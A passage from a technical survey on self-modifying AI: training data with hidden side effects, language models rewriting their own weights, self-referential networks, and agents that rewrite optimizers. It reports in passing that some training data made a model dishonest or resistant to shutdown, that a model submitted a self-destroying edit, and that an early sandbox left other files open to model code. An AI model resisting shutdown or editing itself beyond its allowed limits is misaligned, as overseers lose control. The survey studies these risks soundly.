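A defender of the original objection can reply that an interpreter executes source code exactly as written, whereas gradient descent also makes changes the author never asked for. The two-weight model shows this. Suppose the author wants the answer 5 for the input (1, 1) and trains once on that pair, starting from weights (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. The model predicts 1, the error is 4, and both weights rise by 0.4, to (1.4, 0.4). The answer for (1, 1) improves from 1 to 1.8, but the answer for (1, 0), which the author never mentioned, also changes, from 1 to 1.4.

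The same thing happens in large models. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, note that business-skills data used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model more dishonest. They built an automatic search for such datasets, partly using the method of Thrush and colleagues, and found 6,575 that looked roughly like normal training data but produced one of eight unrelated behaviours. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, and the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

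Reading a dataset was a poor guide to its effects. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to pick which of the eight behaviours a dataset would cause. In 63 percent of trials, the 21 who passed an attention check picked one that it did cause. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because most datasets caused several behaviours. A GPT-5.6 model scored 86 percent, but much of that came from often picking resistance to being shut down, which two thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 percent and the model 57 percent, against 12.5 percent for chance.

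Some of these effects depend on things the data's author does not choose. In subliminal learning, a model with a trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), both models must have started from the same weights, because the numbers carry the trait only to a network that internally links the same patterns to the same bias. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappears when training adjusts all the weights.

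Other side effects transfer more reliably between models. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, 72 percent of the datasets had their effect on all five other models tried, although the search had used only one small model. The share was 53 percent among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. All of these tests used the same training recipe, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the rank or optimizer changes. Some effects also did not reappear when the same model was trained on the same data again.

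All this supports the reply as a description, but the reply draws the line in the wrong place. Like an interpreter, gradient descent computes one definite result from the weights, the data, their order and the settings, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The surprise comes from what the author does not know. Programs also surprise their authors, as bugs show. Writing the weights directly does not remove the surprise either. SELFWRITE's model could not predict whether an edit would help, so a hidden test was needed to check, and in the fifth and last round none of its eight candidates passed.

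Writing training data still differs in degree from programming. A Python programmer can look up what a statement does, and changing one variable normally doesn't affect the others. No manual lists how training on a paragraph will change seven billion weights, and a training step changes nearly all the trainable ones. An author who could better predict these changes would be closer to the programmer's position, and the 57 percent figure suggests that models may get there before people do. A model that could reliably predict how training on its own text would change it would have a much stronger claim to have made the change than one that writes plausible notes and waits for the test results.

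### The student who takes notes

Zweiger and colleagues introduce SEAL by comparing it to a student who rewrites lectures as notes to prepare for a machine learning exam. Some students draw diagrams, others write prose or equations, and most learn more this way than by rereading the material.

The comparison with a student is a good answer to the objection that SEAL's model does not know what will happen to its weights. The student does not know which connections in her brain will change, and she did not choose the biology that changes them, but we still say that she taught herself the subject. The model's ignorance of the mechanism should not count against it either.

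The comparison to a student writing notes fits SEAL less well. A student learns something by writing notes, but the model's weights stay the same while it writes, and all the lasting change comes from a later step that a script runs. The student can also notice that she hasn't understood a page, go back to it, and stop when she knows it. In SEAL's passage experiment, the script made ten passes over the text regardless of what the model had absorbed. The closest human equivalent of the outer loop would be a student who writes five sets of notes, has a copy of herself study each set and sit the exam, discards the copies, and then practises writing notes like the winning set.

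The comparison is most useful at that last step because it separates two kinds of learning. A student who reads her notes knows more about the subject, but one who finds that diagrams work for her and uses them in the next course has changed how she studies, which is closer to what people mean by self-modification. SEAL's outer loop produces a change of the second kind, though it selects habits by their results on an exam that other people set.

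Zweiger and colleagues also stress that different people need different notes, which suggests that a model might write best for itself. The tie with GPT-4.1 gives that idea little support, but GPT-4.1 is a much stronger writer, which could hide a real advantage from writing for oneself. A fairer test would compare two equally capable models, each trained on its own notes and on the other's.

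## Models that write their own weights without gradient descent

In every system so far, a model supplied text or settings and an optimizer computed the new weights. In November 2026 several research groups left out the optimizer. They gave language models tools to inspect and replace a network's weights, and let the models decide what to change. Takehi and colleagues described this kind of direct weight editing in a blog post that month and call it weight-space programming.

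### A stronger model edits a weaker one

Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit networks far smaller than itself. Ahmed (2026) summarises their results in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5 percent of its weights. It also changed 131,072 of the 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, which raised that model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

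Models that edit weights without gradient descent seldom output the new values one by one. In *WeightCode* (2026), for instance, a language model writes a program that measures another network and uses the measurements to compute weight changes. The program may change at most 20 percent of the weights, and test results determine which candidate program is kept.

Other groups found limits. *WeightBench* (2026) reports that models could write small working control networks from scratch but were not precise enough to make small repairs. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the strongest available models edited weaker ones about as well as fine-tuning did, partly by using prior knowledge of the task. The paper concludes that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy", since people can read from the weights what the edit did.

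Ahmed asked how well an editor understands the weights it reads. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. It did well at local arithmetic and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it named CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset, as the training data even for networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed reordered a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, the model still identified which outputs belonged together, but every pair of classes it named was wrong. Ahmed concludes that the model combined arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets, and warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding.

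### Weakening one direction

Many of these edits have the same simple form. For each token, a layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers called a hidden state. Suppose the average hidden state differs between answers that go well and answers that go badly. The difference between the two averages can be pictured as an arrow, and scaling it to length one gives a direction u.

Each layer writes into the hidden state through output matrices. To weaken what a matrix W writes along u, the editor replaces it with

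W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

where α sets the strength. The row uᵀW measures how much each input makes W write along u, and multiplying by u turns that amount back into a change of the matrix.

If W has rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) and u is (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) produces the output (5, 0). Its component along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 4. With α = 0.5, W_new has rows (4.1, −1.2) and (−1.2, 3.4), so the same input now produces (4.1, −1.2). The component along u has halved to 2.46 − 0.96 = 1.5, while the perpendicular component is still 3.28 + 0.72 = 4.

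The edit multiplies the part along u by 1 − α and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. An α of 0.05 shrinks that part by 5 percent, and an α of 1 deletes it. An α of 5 multiplies it by −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as strong. The edit changes every number in this matrix, but the change is a single column times a single row, so a rank-1 LoRA adapter can store it.

### A 27B model edits itself

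Takehi and colleagues left to future work the idea of a model editing its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model being repaired is also the one writing the code, but an edit takes effect only in test runs and never changes the model's reasoning during the session.

A session begins with the model's own graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model can then run Python code up to 200 times to read its weights and write new ones. It can also use 20 "forward passes", which here are requests to run the network on a whole batch of text. One pass might answer dozens of problems with and without the current edit, using the same random seeds, or return hidden states for chosen answers. The software blocks any code that computes gradients or runs an optimizer.

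Nearly all the answers the model finished were correct, but it often ran out of tokens before finishing, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Some failures were loops. In one, the base model repeated a single sentence 549 times.

In an early session, the model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. It first edited layers 56 and 48 of its 64, where the difference was large, but its tests mostly showed harm. It then moved to layer 8, computed a direction from 20 answers of each kind, and weakened that direction by 5 percent in the layer's two output matrices. Fan and colleagues tested this edit on 490 problems that had not appeared in any session, with eight answers to each. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, a gain that was barely statistically significant.

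The next eight sessions included a new check. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it once on 256 reserved practice problems and showed the model the result. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

| Session | Edit | Outcome | Change on the 490 problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in seven layers | Submitted | +0.5, within chance |
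| 2 | Subtracted one direction at layer 63 with α = 5 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None survived the model's own tests | Withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed a decay rate in one layer or nine | Withdrew after the check | – |
| 8 | Raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 |

The best result came from raising the time-step bias of the model's linear-attention layers, the setting changed in sessions 1 and 8, rather than from a direction edit. These layers carry a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, raising the bias makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Accuracy rose 6.6 points to 63.8 percent, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, so most of the gain came from finishing more answers. The improvement is useful, but the model found it by changing one setting by the same amount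 throughout the network, which looks more like tuning than like rewriting a mechanism it understood.

Each of the eight sessions that Fan and colleagues report starts from the base weights, and a newly submitted edit replaces the previous one instead of adding to it. The sessions differ only in their random seeds. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over the sessions, and their chart shows this, but the rise depends on the order of the three submitted edits. In the opposite order, the same rule would have taken accuracy from 63.8 percent down to 57.8. Three unrelated results fall in ascending order one time in six. The sessions show that the model can sometimes improve itself in a single attempt, but they don't test whether an edited model would make better edits.

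The check on reserved problems also predicted the final results poorly. It showed the same 2.5-point gain for sessions 1 and 8, though one session's edit had almost no benefit in the final evaluation and the other's was the best of all. One possible reason is that the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to help, it is hard to know whether the model edited badly or whether no small edit could have helped. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault they knew could be repaired. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times the matrix's usual spread of values. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems, while the intact model solved 58.5 percent.

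The model's only information was that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt. It first identified the early layers as the likely source, because hidden states in the copy grew enormously with depth, and its first repairs failed. It then used code to compare the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight in the layer 30 matrix was 1,397 times the median, and no other matrix had a ratio above 162. The model capped every weight at 15 times its matrix's median in the layer 30 matrix and in 19 early-layer matrices that it had also identified as possibly corrupt.

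The repaired copy solved 33.0 percent of the test problems. On six sets of questions about images, which no session had used, its score rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 for the intact model. Fan and colleagues later tested parts of the repair separately. The copy solved 55.0 percent of the test problems when they capped only the layer 30 matrix, but just one of 200 when they capped only the other 19. The model had found the right fault, but capping healthy matrices as well lowered the copy's score by 22 points.

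The repair did not recover the lost values. The capped rows bear no relation to the originals, but capping them made the noise small enough to do little harm. The fault was also easy to see. Noise 20 or 60 times the usual spread did not break the model, so Fan and colleagues had to use noise that stood out by an order of magnitude. The model doing the repairing ran on healthy weights throughout, so the experiment was closer to one copy of a model repairing another than to a model repairing itself.

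### Where the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same two tasks to three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights.

None of the three models repaired its damaged copy. The 2B model made no edit. Nine in ten pieces of its code failed, it never ran itself, and it wrote that it was a text model with no weights to change. The 4B model tested its edits 17 times, and each time the edited version solved no problems, while the original solved 40 to 50 percent. It kept adding edits until it had changed 240 blocks of weights, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers and tested the results on problems it already got wrong, so these tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

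Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, and the repair task supports this, since all four model sizes worked under the same limits there. The comparison on the models' own weights is less controlled. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27B model also withdrew its edit. Its gains came in later sessions with shorter answers, which let it run more tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions. Each smaller model also had only one complete attempt at each task, so the evidence for a size threshold comes from a few runs in one model family.

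The model sizes differed mostly in how they used evidence. The 27B model dropped edits when its test results were against them. Direct editing is dangerous for a model that keeps such edits, because no loss function pushes a bad edit back towards sensible values.

### SELFWRITE: the edited model edits next

Fan and colleagues mention, as a next step, further rounds in which the edited model works on its own edit. Zhang and Li's SELFWRITE system already does this. It uses Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, and problems from a competition mathematics collection.

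At the start of each generation, the current model answers 500 new problems four times each. Eight independent sessions of that model then study the results. Each session has up to 30 rounds of tool use, in which it can reread its right and wrong answers, look for the dominant patterns in a weight matrix, and compare activations on problems it solved and problems it failed. It then returns a program that builds one edit. The typical edit described in the instructions is the direction edit above, with u taken from the difference between wrong and right answers.

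Software checks that each candidate's edit to any one matrix has a rank of at most 64 and an overall size of at most a tenth of the matrix's own. It then scores each candidate once on a gate set of 500 problems that the model never sees, with four answers per problem. If the largest gain is above zero, the candidate that achieved it is permanently added to the weights, and the edited model runs the next generation.

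Since the gate involves 2,000 answers, each gain corresponds to a small number of answers.

| Generation | Gate accuracy afterwards (%) | Gain (points) | Net extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95 | – | – |
| 1 | 75.15 | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and Li also kept a separate test set of 500 problems that they did not use to choose edits. They report scores on it only for the original and final models. Accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, and the share of problems solved in at least one of four tries rose from 82.60 to 84.80 percent.

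### Adding up and compounding

Gains this small are hard to tell from luck. A model's answers vary from run to run, so even a useless edit will score a little above or below the original. Fan and colleagues used almost as many problems as Zhang and Li and twice as many answers to each, and the 95 percent interval for session 1's edit still ran from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.9. Zhang and Li's software computes such an interval for every candidate, but the acceptance rule doesn't use it, and in generation 3 a gain of two answers in 2,000 was enough for acceptance.

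Picking the best of eight makes the problem worse. Suppose none of the eight candidates is a real improvement, and their scores vary around the original's with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest score will still beat the original's by about 0.7 points on average. The last three positive gains, of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70, are no larger than that.

The gate also used the same 500 problems for all 40 candidates over five generations. Later sessions had no access to the problems, but they did have earlier candidates' scores and the best programs so far, so edits can drift towards whatever suits these particular problems. The gain on the untouched test set was 1.45 points, a little over half the 2.50 points on the gate, as one would expect if selection had inflated the gate figure. That is 29 more correct answers in 2,000, and Zhang and Li give no interval for it. The real improvement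 is most likely about a point, though the results would also fit a smaller one.

SELFWRITE's edits add up, because each accepted edit stays in the weights, but the record shows no sign that they compound. Compounding would require earlier edits to make the model better at writing later ones. The largest gain came first, from the unedited model, and the fifth generation found none.

Zhang and Li nevertheless write that "the editor improves together with the model it edits". Their gate measures skill at mathematics problems, which may have little to do with skill at changing weights. Even rising gains would have been ambiguous, because later sessions had a growing record of what had worked, which could also have helped a model with unchanged weights. Separating a better editor from a better record would require a swap test, in which the original and edited models work as editors from the same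 starting weights, and Zhang and Li did not run one.

### What people still decided

In both experiments the model chose the layers, the directions and the strengths. People settled most of the rest.

| | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics, with instructions to fix the failure that the graded answers show | Mathematics |
| Tools | Python, a ready-made function for direction edits, 20 passes and 200 code runs | Python, a larger set of editing functions, 30 rounds, a suggested edit in the instructions |
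| Limits on the edit | No change to the input embedding, last normalisation or output layer, and no uniform rescaling of a matrix | Rank of at most 64 and a tenth of the matrix's size |
| Grading | Automatic comparison with reference answers | Automatic comparison with reference answers |
| Acceptance | The model submits or withdraws | Largest positive gain on the gate set |
| Editor in the next round | The original model | The edited model |

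Neither model could change its architecture or the software that ran the sessions. The two studies differ most in how edits are accepted. Zhang and Li used a fixed rule, which they consider a safety feature because the model's own judgement never decides. Fan and colleagues let the model decide. Only the 27B model did this well, and the 9B model showed the risk by choosing to submit an edit that destroyed it.

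In the earlier sessions, nothing prevented the model's code from opening other files on the machine, including the undamaged weights. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs afterwards and found that none had opened a weight file or a test problem. They sealed the environment for the eight later sessions.

### Does a model need a description of itself?

In July 2026, before either experiment, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Zhang and Li) set out a general condition for complete self-modification. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on how a machine could build a copy of itself. He found that the machine must carry a blueprint of itself, which it both follows and copies. He also suspected that machines below some threshold of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold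 for self-improvement, the introspection threshold, which a system crosses when it can run a model of its own workings, judge the result and change itself accordingly.

Their proof that a self-description is necessary assumes a system that can work out and make any chosen change to any part of itself while leaving the rest as it was. Such a system can also make the empty change, which alters nothing, and this requires it to produce its own complete code. But a finite program cannot contain a full literal copy of itself, because a part is always shorter than the whole. The system must therefore store a compact description of itself and machinery that expands it. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, work this way.

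The proof assumes that the system computes its own changes and is not given its own code. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to language models, whose descriptions of themselves would have to cover their weights, though not as a literal copy. They saw no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in a prompt. They argue that without a faithful model of itself, such a system cannot predict what its own modifications will do.

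One step of the proof, that a self-modifying system must produce all of its own code, is open to question. This is true of a system that writes out its whole successor, but a system that edits in place doesn't need to, just as a Python script can change one line of its own file without reading the others. Both November experiments edited in place by loading a matrix, changing it and saving it.

The November experiments also fall outside the theorem's assumptions, and so cannot refute it, because the researchers supplied the weights as files. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this case, "an operator feeding the model its own weights", and say that the system then needs no inner description but is not autonomous.

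These results do weaken the practical worry about the size of a self-description. Fan and colleagues' model found its fault by having code compute one ratio for each of about a hundred matrices and then reading the results. A description adequate for one repair can evidently be short, and ordinary tools can produce it on request. Complete self-modification would need much more, because the description would have to be adequate for any change, including changes to parts that both teams had placed out of reach.

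The results fit what Zhang and colleagues expected about prediction. The 27B model could not tell in advance which of its edits would work. In three of its eight sessions, everything it tried failed its own tests. In the repair, it was right about the main fault but wrong about 19 other matrices. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Even a system with a perfect description of itself would therefore sometimes have to rely on limited trials, so relying on trials does not by itself place a model below the threshold.

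They conjecture that below the threshold, improvement may stay partial, depend on outside support or decay. SELFWRITE's halt in the fifth generation is consistent with this, but it could also have happened because the caps left little room for a useful edit, or because the gate was too noisy to detect one. Stronger evidence would come from having models forecast the effect of each edit before testing it, and checking whether those with better forecasts keep improving for longer.

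It is also unclear whether being the model under repair helped the editor. It learned about its weights and hidden states through code and printed results, which would have looked the same to any other model. GPT-6 Astra worked on much smaller networks from the outside, and in at least one case it tested its work by running forward passes of the small network. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Zhang and Li report a trial in which an equally capable outsider edited the same weights with the same tools.

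## Networks and training runs whose learning rule can change

In SELFWRITE, a model changed its own weights several times, but the procedure for proposing and accepting changes stayed the same. Other research treats the learning procedure as something a system can learn too. Jürgen Schmidhuber took up this idea in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*. An ordinary learning program gets better at a task by following a strategy that its programmer chose. In the thesis, the strategies are also learned, through an evolutionary process in which programs that modify other programs also vary and compete.

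This idea leads to a regress. Whatever improves the learning rule is itself a rule that somebody has to choose. A designer can add another rule to improve that one, but the designer still has to choose the topmost rule. One way to avoid the regress is to let a learning rule act on itself.

### A network that addresses its own weights

In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber described a network that could do this. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next. Each connection has a binary address, so a network with 1,024 connections needs addresses of ten digits. To read a weight, the network puts an address on ten of its units, and the weight's value appears on a special input unit at the next step. To change a weight, it puts an address on ten other units, called mod, and an amount Δ on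 one more. Every weight w then follows this rule:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

The function g is 1 when the weight's address, adr(w), matches the address on the mod units, and close to zero otherwise. If the mod units hold 0000000101 and Δ is 0.3, the weight at that address rises by 0.3 and the other 1,023 barely change. Other input units receive the network's errors. The connections that produce the addresses and amounts also have addresses, so the network can change how it changes its weights, and can change that process in turn.

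A network with random weights will make random changes, however. Schmidhuber therefore supplied an initial learning algorithm from outside, and it was gradient descent. After each training sequence, the algorithm adjusts the weights with which the network begins:

w(1) ← w(1) − η ∂E/∂w(1)

The evaluation E also came from outside. It is half the squared difference between the network's outputs and the target outputs, summed over the whole sequence. Because g is a smooth function, the effect of a starting weight on this error can be calculated through every change that the network makes to itself. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting weights towards ones that lead to useful self-modification.

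The network's own changes last only until the sequence ends, since the next sequence begins from the adjusted starting weights. In SEAL, too, the model directs temporary changes and a fixed rule makes the lasting ones. The 1993 network had full control over its weights while it ran, but it could not alter its wiring, the gradient rule, or the error measure and targets by which the designer judged its performance.

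Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment to show that such algorithms were possible, and he ran no tests. The algorithm has to store the effect of every starting weight on every current weight, which means about a million numbers for 1,024 connections and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion weights. He also expected gradient descent to get stuck often, because the error would depend on the starting weights in an unusually complicated way.

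### A matrix that writes its own updates

Schmidhuber and three co-authors returned to the idea almost thirty years later with a much cheaper design. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the one-weight-at-a-time addressing with an update that can change the whole matrix at once. For each input x, the matrix W goes through three steps:

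1. y, k, q, β = W φ(x)
2. v̄ = W φ(k) and v = W φ(q)
3. W_new = W + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying a column by a row to give a grid of numbers, as in the direction edits that language models have made to weights.

In the first step, the matrix produces its ordinary output y, along with a key k, a query q and a learning rate β for its own update. In the second, it processes the key and the query as if they were inputs, returning v̄ for the key and v for the query. The third step changes the matrix so that it will return something closer to v for the key, and β sets how much closer.

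For example, a layer with two inputs and one output has a matrix with two columns and six rows: one row for the output, two each for the key and the query, and one for the learning rate.

| What the rows produce | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 6 |
| Key (two rows) | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Query (two rows) | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Learning rate | 0 | 4 |

If the input is (10, 0), φ turns it into almost exactly (1, 0), so the matrix returns its first column, which contains an output of 2, a key of (10, 0), a query of (0, 10) and a β of 0. The key selects column 1 and the query selects column 2, so the update moves column 1 towards column 2. It moves half the distance because σ(0) is 0.5. The output entry rises from 2 to 4, and the learning-rate entry rises from 0 to 2. When the same input arrives again, the layer returns 4 and β is 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the first update has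 raised the share of the remaining distance that column 1 moves from 50 to about 88 percent.

Gradient descent still trains the starting values of the matrix, as in 1993, and nothing else in the layer. In practice, the matrix uses four learning rates instead of one, with a separate rate for each of the parts that produce the output, the key, the query and the learning rates themselves.

Irie and colleagues tested the layer on few-shot image classification, in which a network classifies a new image after seeing a few labelled images from each of five classes. They compared it with DeltaNet, a similar model that uses a separate set of fixed weights to write the updates. On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, both scored 47.0 percent with one example per class. With five examples, the self-modifying matrix scored 61.4 percent and DeltaNet 62.7. On handwritten characters, the self-modifying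 matrix scored 97.4 percent and DeltaNet 97.2. A method designed for few-shot tasks did better on the photographs, scoring 53.8 percent with one example per class and 67.1 with five.

The ability to change the updating process should matter more when the task changes. In a second experiment, the network classified a stream of images that switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. The self-modifying matrix classified 53.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4 percent for DeltaNet. The gap was almost zero for the first image of each class, when any network can only guess, and 3.2 points for the tenth. The advantage is modest, since DeltaNet adapted nearly as well with fixed weights controlling its updates.

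### What a network with fixed weights can imitate

Kirsch and Schmidhuber proved that for every self-referential network, there is a network with fixed weights and enough memory that gives the same outputs for every sequence of inputs.

The proof constructs the second network as an emulator of the first. An emulator for the layer in the table would hold the layer's twelve entries as activations, and its own weights would encode the arithmetic of the three update steps. For each input, the emulator reads the current entries from memory, calculates the output and the new entries, and stores the new entries for the next input. The entries change exactly as they would in the original layer. The emulator's weights stay the same, just as a Python interpreter stays the same while it runs a script that rewrites itself.

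Conversely, any network with fixed weights is a self-referential network that leaves some of its variables unchanged, so the two kinds can compute the same functions.

Because of this equivalence, a fixed component does not by itself limit what a system can learn to do, though the proof does not address the memory or computation required. The emulator must be large enough to store every variable of the network it imitates and carry out all its updates. One kind of network may also be easier to train than the other. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude only that self-referential networks have no advantage in what they can represent as long as an outside algorithm sets the starting values.

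They also showed that a network must reuse its activations to control all its weights. A square layer with 1,000 activations has a million weights, so each activation must contribute to many weight changes. Irie and colleagues' matrix reuses activations by multiplying a column by a row.

### More running time for better versions

Both kinds of network need good starting values, and gradient descent had always supplied them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to remove this last outside optimization, which they call meta-optimization because it optimizes the learning process. They replaced it with a method called fitness monotonic execution.

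The method begins with a pool of one or more self-referential networks whose variables are random. A script picks a network from the pool, choosing those that have earned more reward per step more often, and runs it on the task for a set number of steps. The network changes its own variables as it runs, and the script adds the changed version to the pool and picks again. The script never proposes changes to the networks, and the method uses no gradients. To save space, the pool keeps only recent versions, sorted into buckets by performance, and the script draws from the better buckets exponentially more often.

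Here the equivalence with fixed-weight networks no longer holds. Without an outside optimizer, nothing gives useful values to the weights a network cannot change. Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that random fixed values might still work, but they did not try this.

They ran three small experiments with a network adapted from Irie and colleagues' design. The first was a two-armed bandit, a game in which one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose the rewarding lever. Hill climbing, a simple method that adds random noise to the variables and keeps the best result, did just as well, so on this task the network's own changes were no more useful than random noise.

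The second task was cart-pole, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The self-modifying networks learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps, and hill climbing improved more slowly, even with tuned noise. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the method selects for good ways of self-modifying as well as good play. The gap fits that reading, but it would also appear if the networks' changes suited cart-pole better than random noise from the start. The comparison doesn't measure whether later versions modify themselves better than earlier ones.

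In the third experiment, the two levers swapped at random times. Only networks that received the last reward as an input learned to switch levers after a swap. The surviving networks had therefore learned how to learn from reward, at least in a very simple game.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is a minimal meta-optimizer. One reason to say it isn't is that an optimizer usually dictates how to change a solution in response to feedback, whereas here each network generates its own changes. But hill climbing uses the same kind of selection and is called an optimizer. People also chose the reward, the odds of selection and the form of the network's layers, and no network could alter any of these. The method is best described as an optimizer that selects changes without designing them. Schmidhuber's older success-story algorithm and Gödel machine also filter self-modifications.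 The first undoes them when the average reward falls, and the second requires a proof before making them.

### Agents that rewrite the optimizer

Other researchers kept training separate from the network and tried to learn a better optimizer. In 2016, two groups trained systems to produce the weight updates that a hand-written rule would normally compute, and VeLO later scaled this up across many tasks. These learned optimizers respond to what happens in training, but their own rule stays fixed once they are in use.

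In 2026, language models began to change the learning rule. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), agents replaced a recommendation model's optimizer, Adagrad, with RMSprop and chose its settings. Both optimizers use past gradients to adjust the size of each weight's step. After exploring hundreds of designs, the agents also added a multiplicative gate to the model's architecture.

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) describes OPAL, a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 acts as an agent within a single training run. The agent writes one program that computes the weight update at every step and another that takes measurements of the training that the agent chooses. It regularly reads these measurements and can rewrite both programs while the run continues.

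One of its measurements compares consecutive slopes. In a model with a single weight w, a loss of (w − 5)² and a learning rate of 1, the weight jumps from 2 to 8 and back, and the slope alternates between −6 and 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slope goes from −6 to −4.8 after the first step. Slopes that keep changing sign therefore suggest that the steps are too long. In an image generator, the agent found this pattern in one module and cut that module's learning rate to 0.3 times the standard value, and then to 0.15 times. In a language model, it noticed that some weights had values around 15, where the number format can only represent steps of 0.0625. Rounding would have erased a change of 0.02, so the agent switched those weights to a finer format.

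Bai and colleagues also tested how OPAL handles unexpected problems by inserting four stretches of random images and labels into an image classifier's training data. In the first two stretches, the classifier's test accuracy fell by 50 and then 66 points, roughly as much as with ordinary optimizers. The agent then improved the update rule in response, writing and tuning a filter that held back batches with unusually high loss. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and not at all in the fourth, while the comparison methods lost between 28 and 76 points each time.

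OPAL helps less when the alternative is already well tuned. On a small language model for Amharic, the standard recipe ended at 83.48 bits per sentence, where lower is better, and OPAL reduced this to 81.11. A simple search over learning rates found a fixed recipe that did better than OPAL, at 80.89. When OPAL started from that recipe, it reached 80.73. OPAL also gained less on a benchmark that many people had already tuned. Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

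About 100 decisions by the agent in one run cost $6.42, compared with roughly $510 for the graphics processors. Training took 1.3 to 4.4 times as long when it paused for every decision, but at most 1.14 times as long when it continued while the agent decided.

Bai and colleagues still chose the agent's goal. In one test with wrong labels in the training data, they also had to rescale the network's outputs so that the agent could not lower the loss without improving the predictions. The agent keeps no memory between runs, and it is a different model from the network in training, so the network does not change its own learning rule.

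### Carrying lessons from run to run

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) adds a memory that carries over between runs. An agent much like OPAL's edits the optimizer during each run, and a second agent, the meta-agent, studies the results and rewrites the memory for the next run. The memory consists of a prompt, a playbook of advice, a library of tested code and a schedule for making decisions. Over five generations, the meta-agents produced 20 new versions.

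The meta-agents sometimes ran their own experiments. One trained a small image-generating network on an ordinary processor to test Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions. Using Muon for part of the network lowered the loss from 0.188 to 0.174. The meta-agent recorded the idea as a proposal not yet tested on the real task, and when later agents applied it there, their score roughly doubled.

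Lu and colleagues scored each system by how far it beat the original recipe, in standard deviations of that recipe's results. The table compares agents given a plain prompt with agents given the evolved knowledge. The familiar tasks are the three the meta-agents used for feedback, and the other six served only as tests.

| Agent's model | Familiar tasks, plain | Familiar tasks, evolved | New tasks, plain | New tasks, evolved |
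|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.48 | 14.33 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.33 | 14.10 | −0.36 | 3.11 |
| GPT-6.1 | 9.90 | 14.21 | 0.80 | 4.30 |

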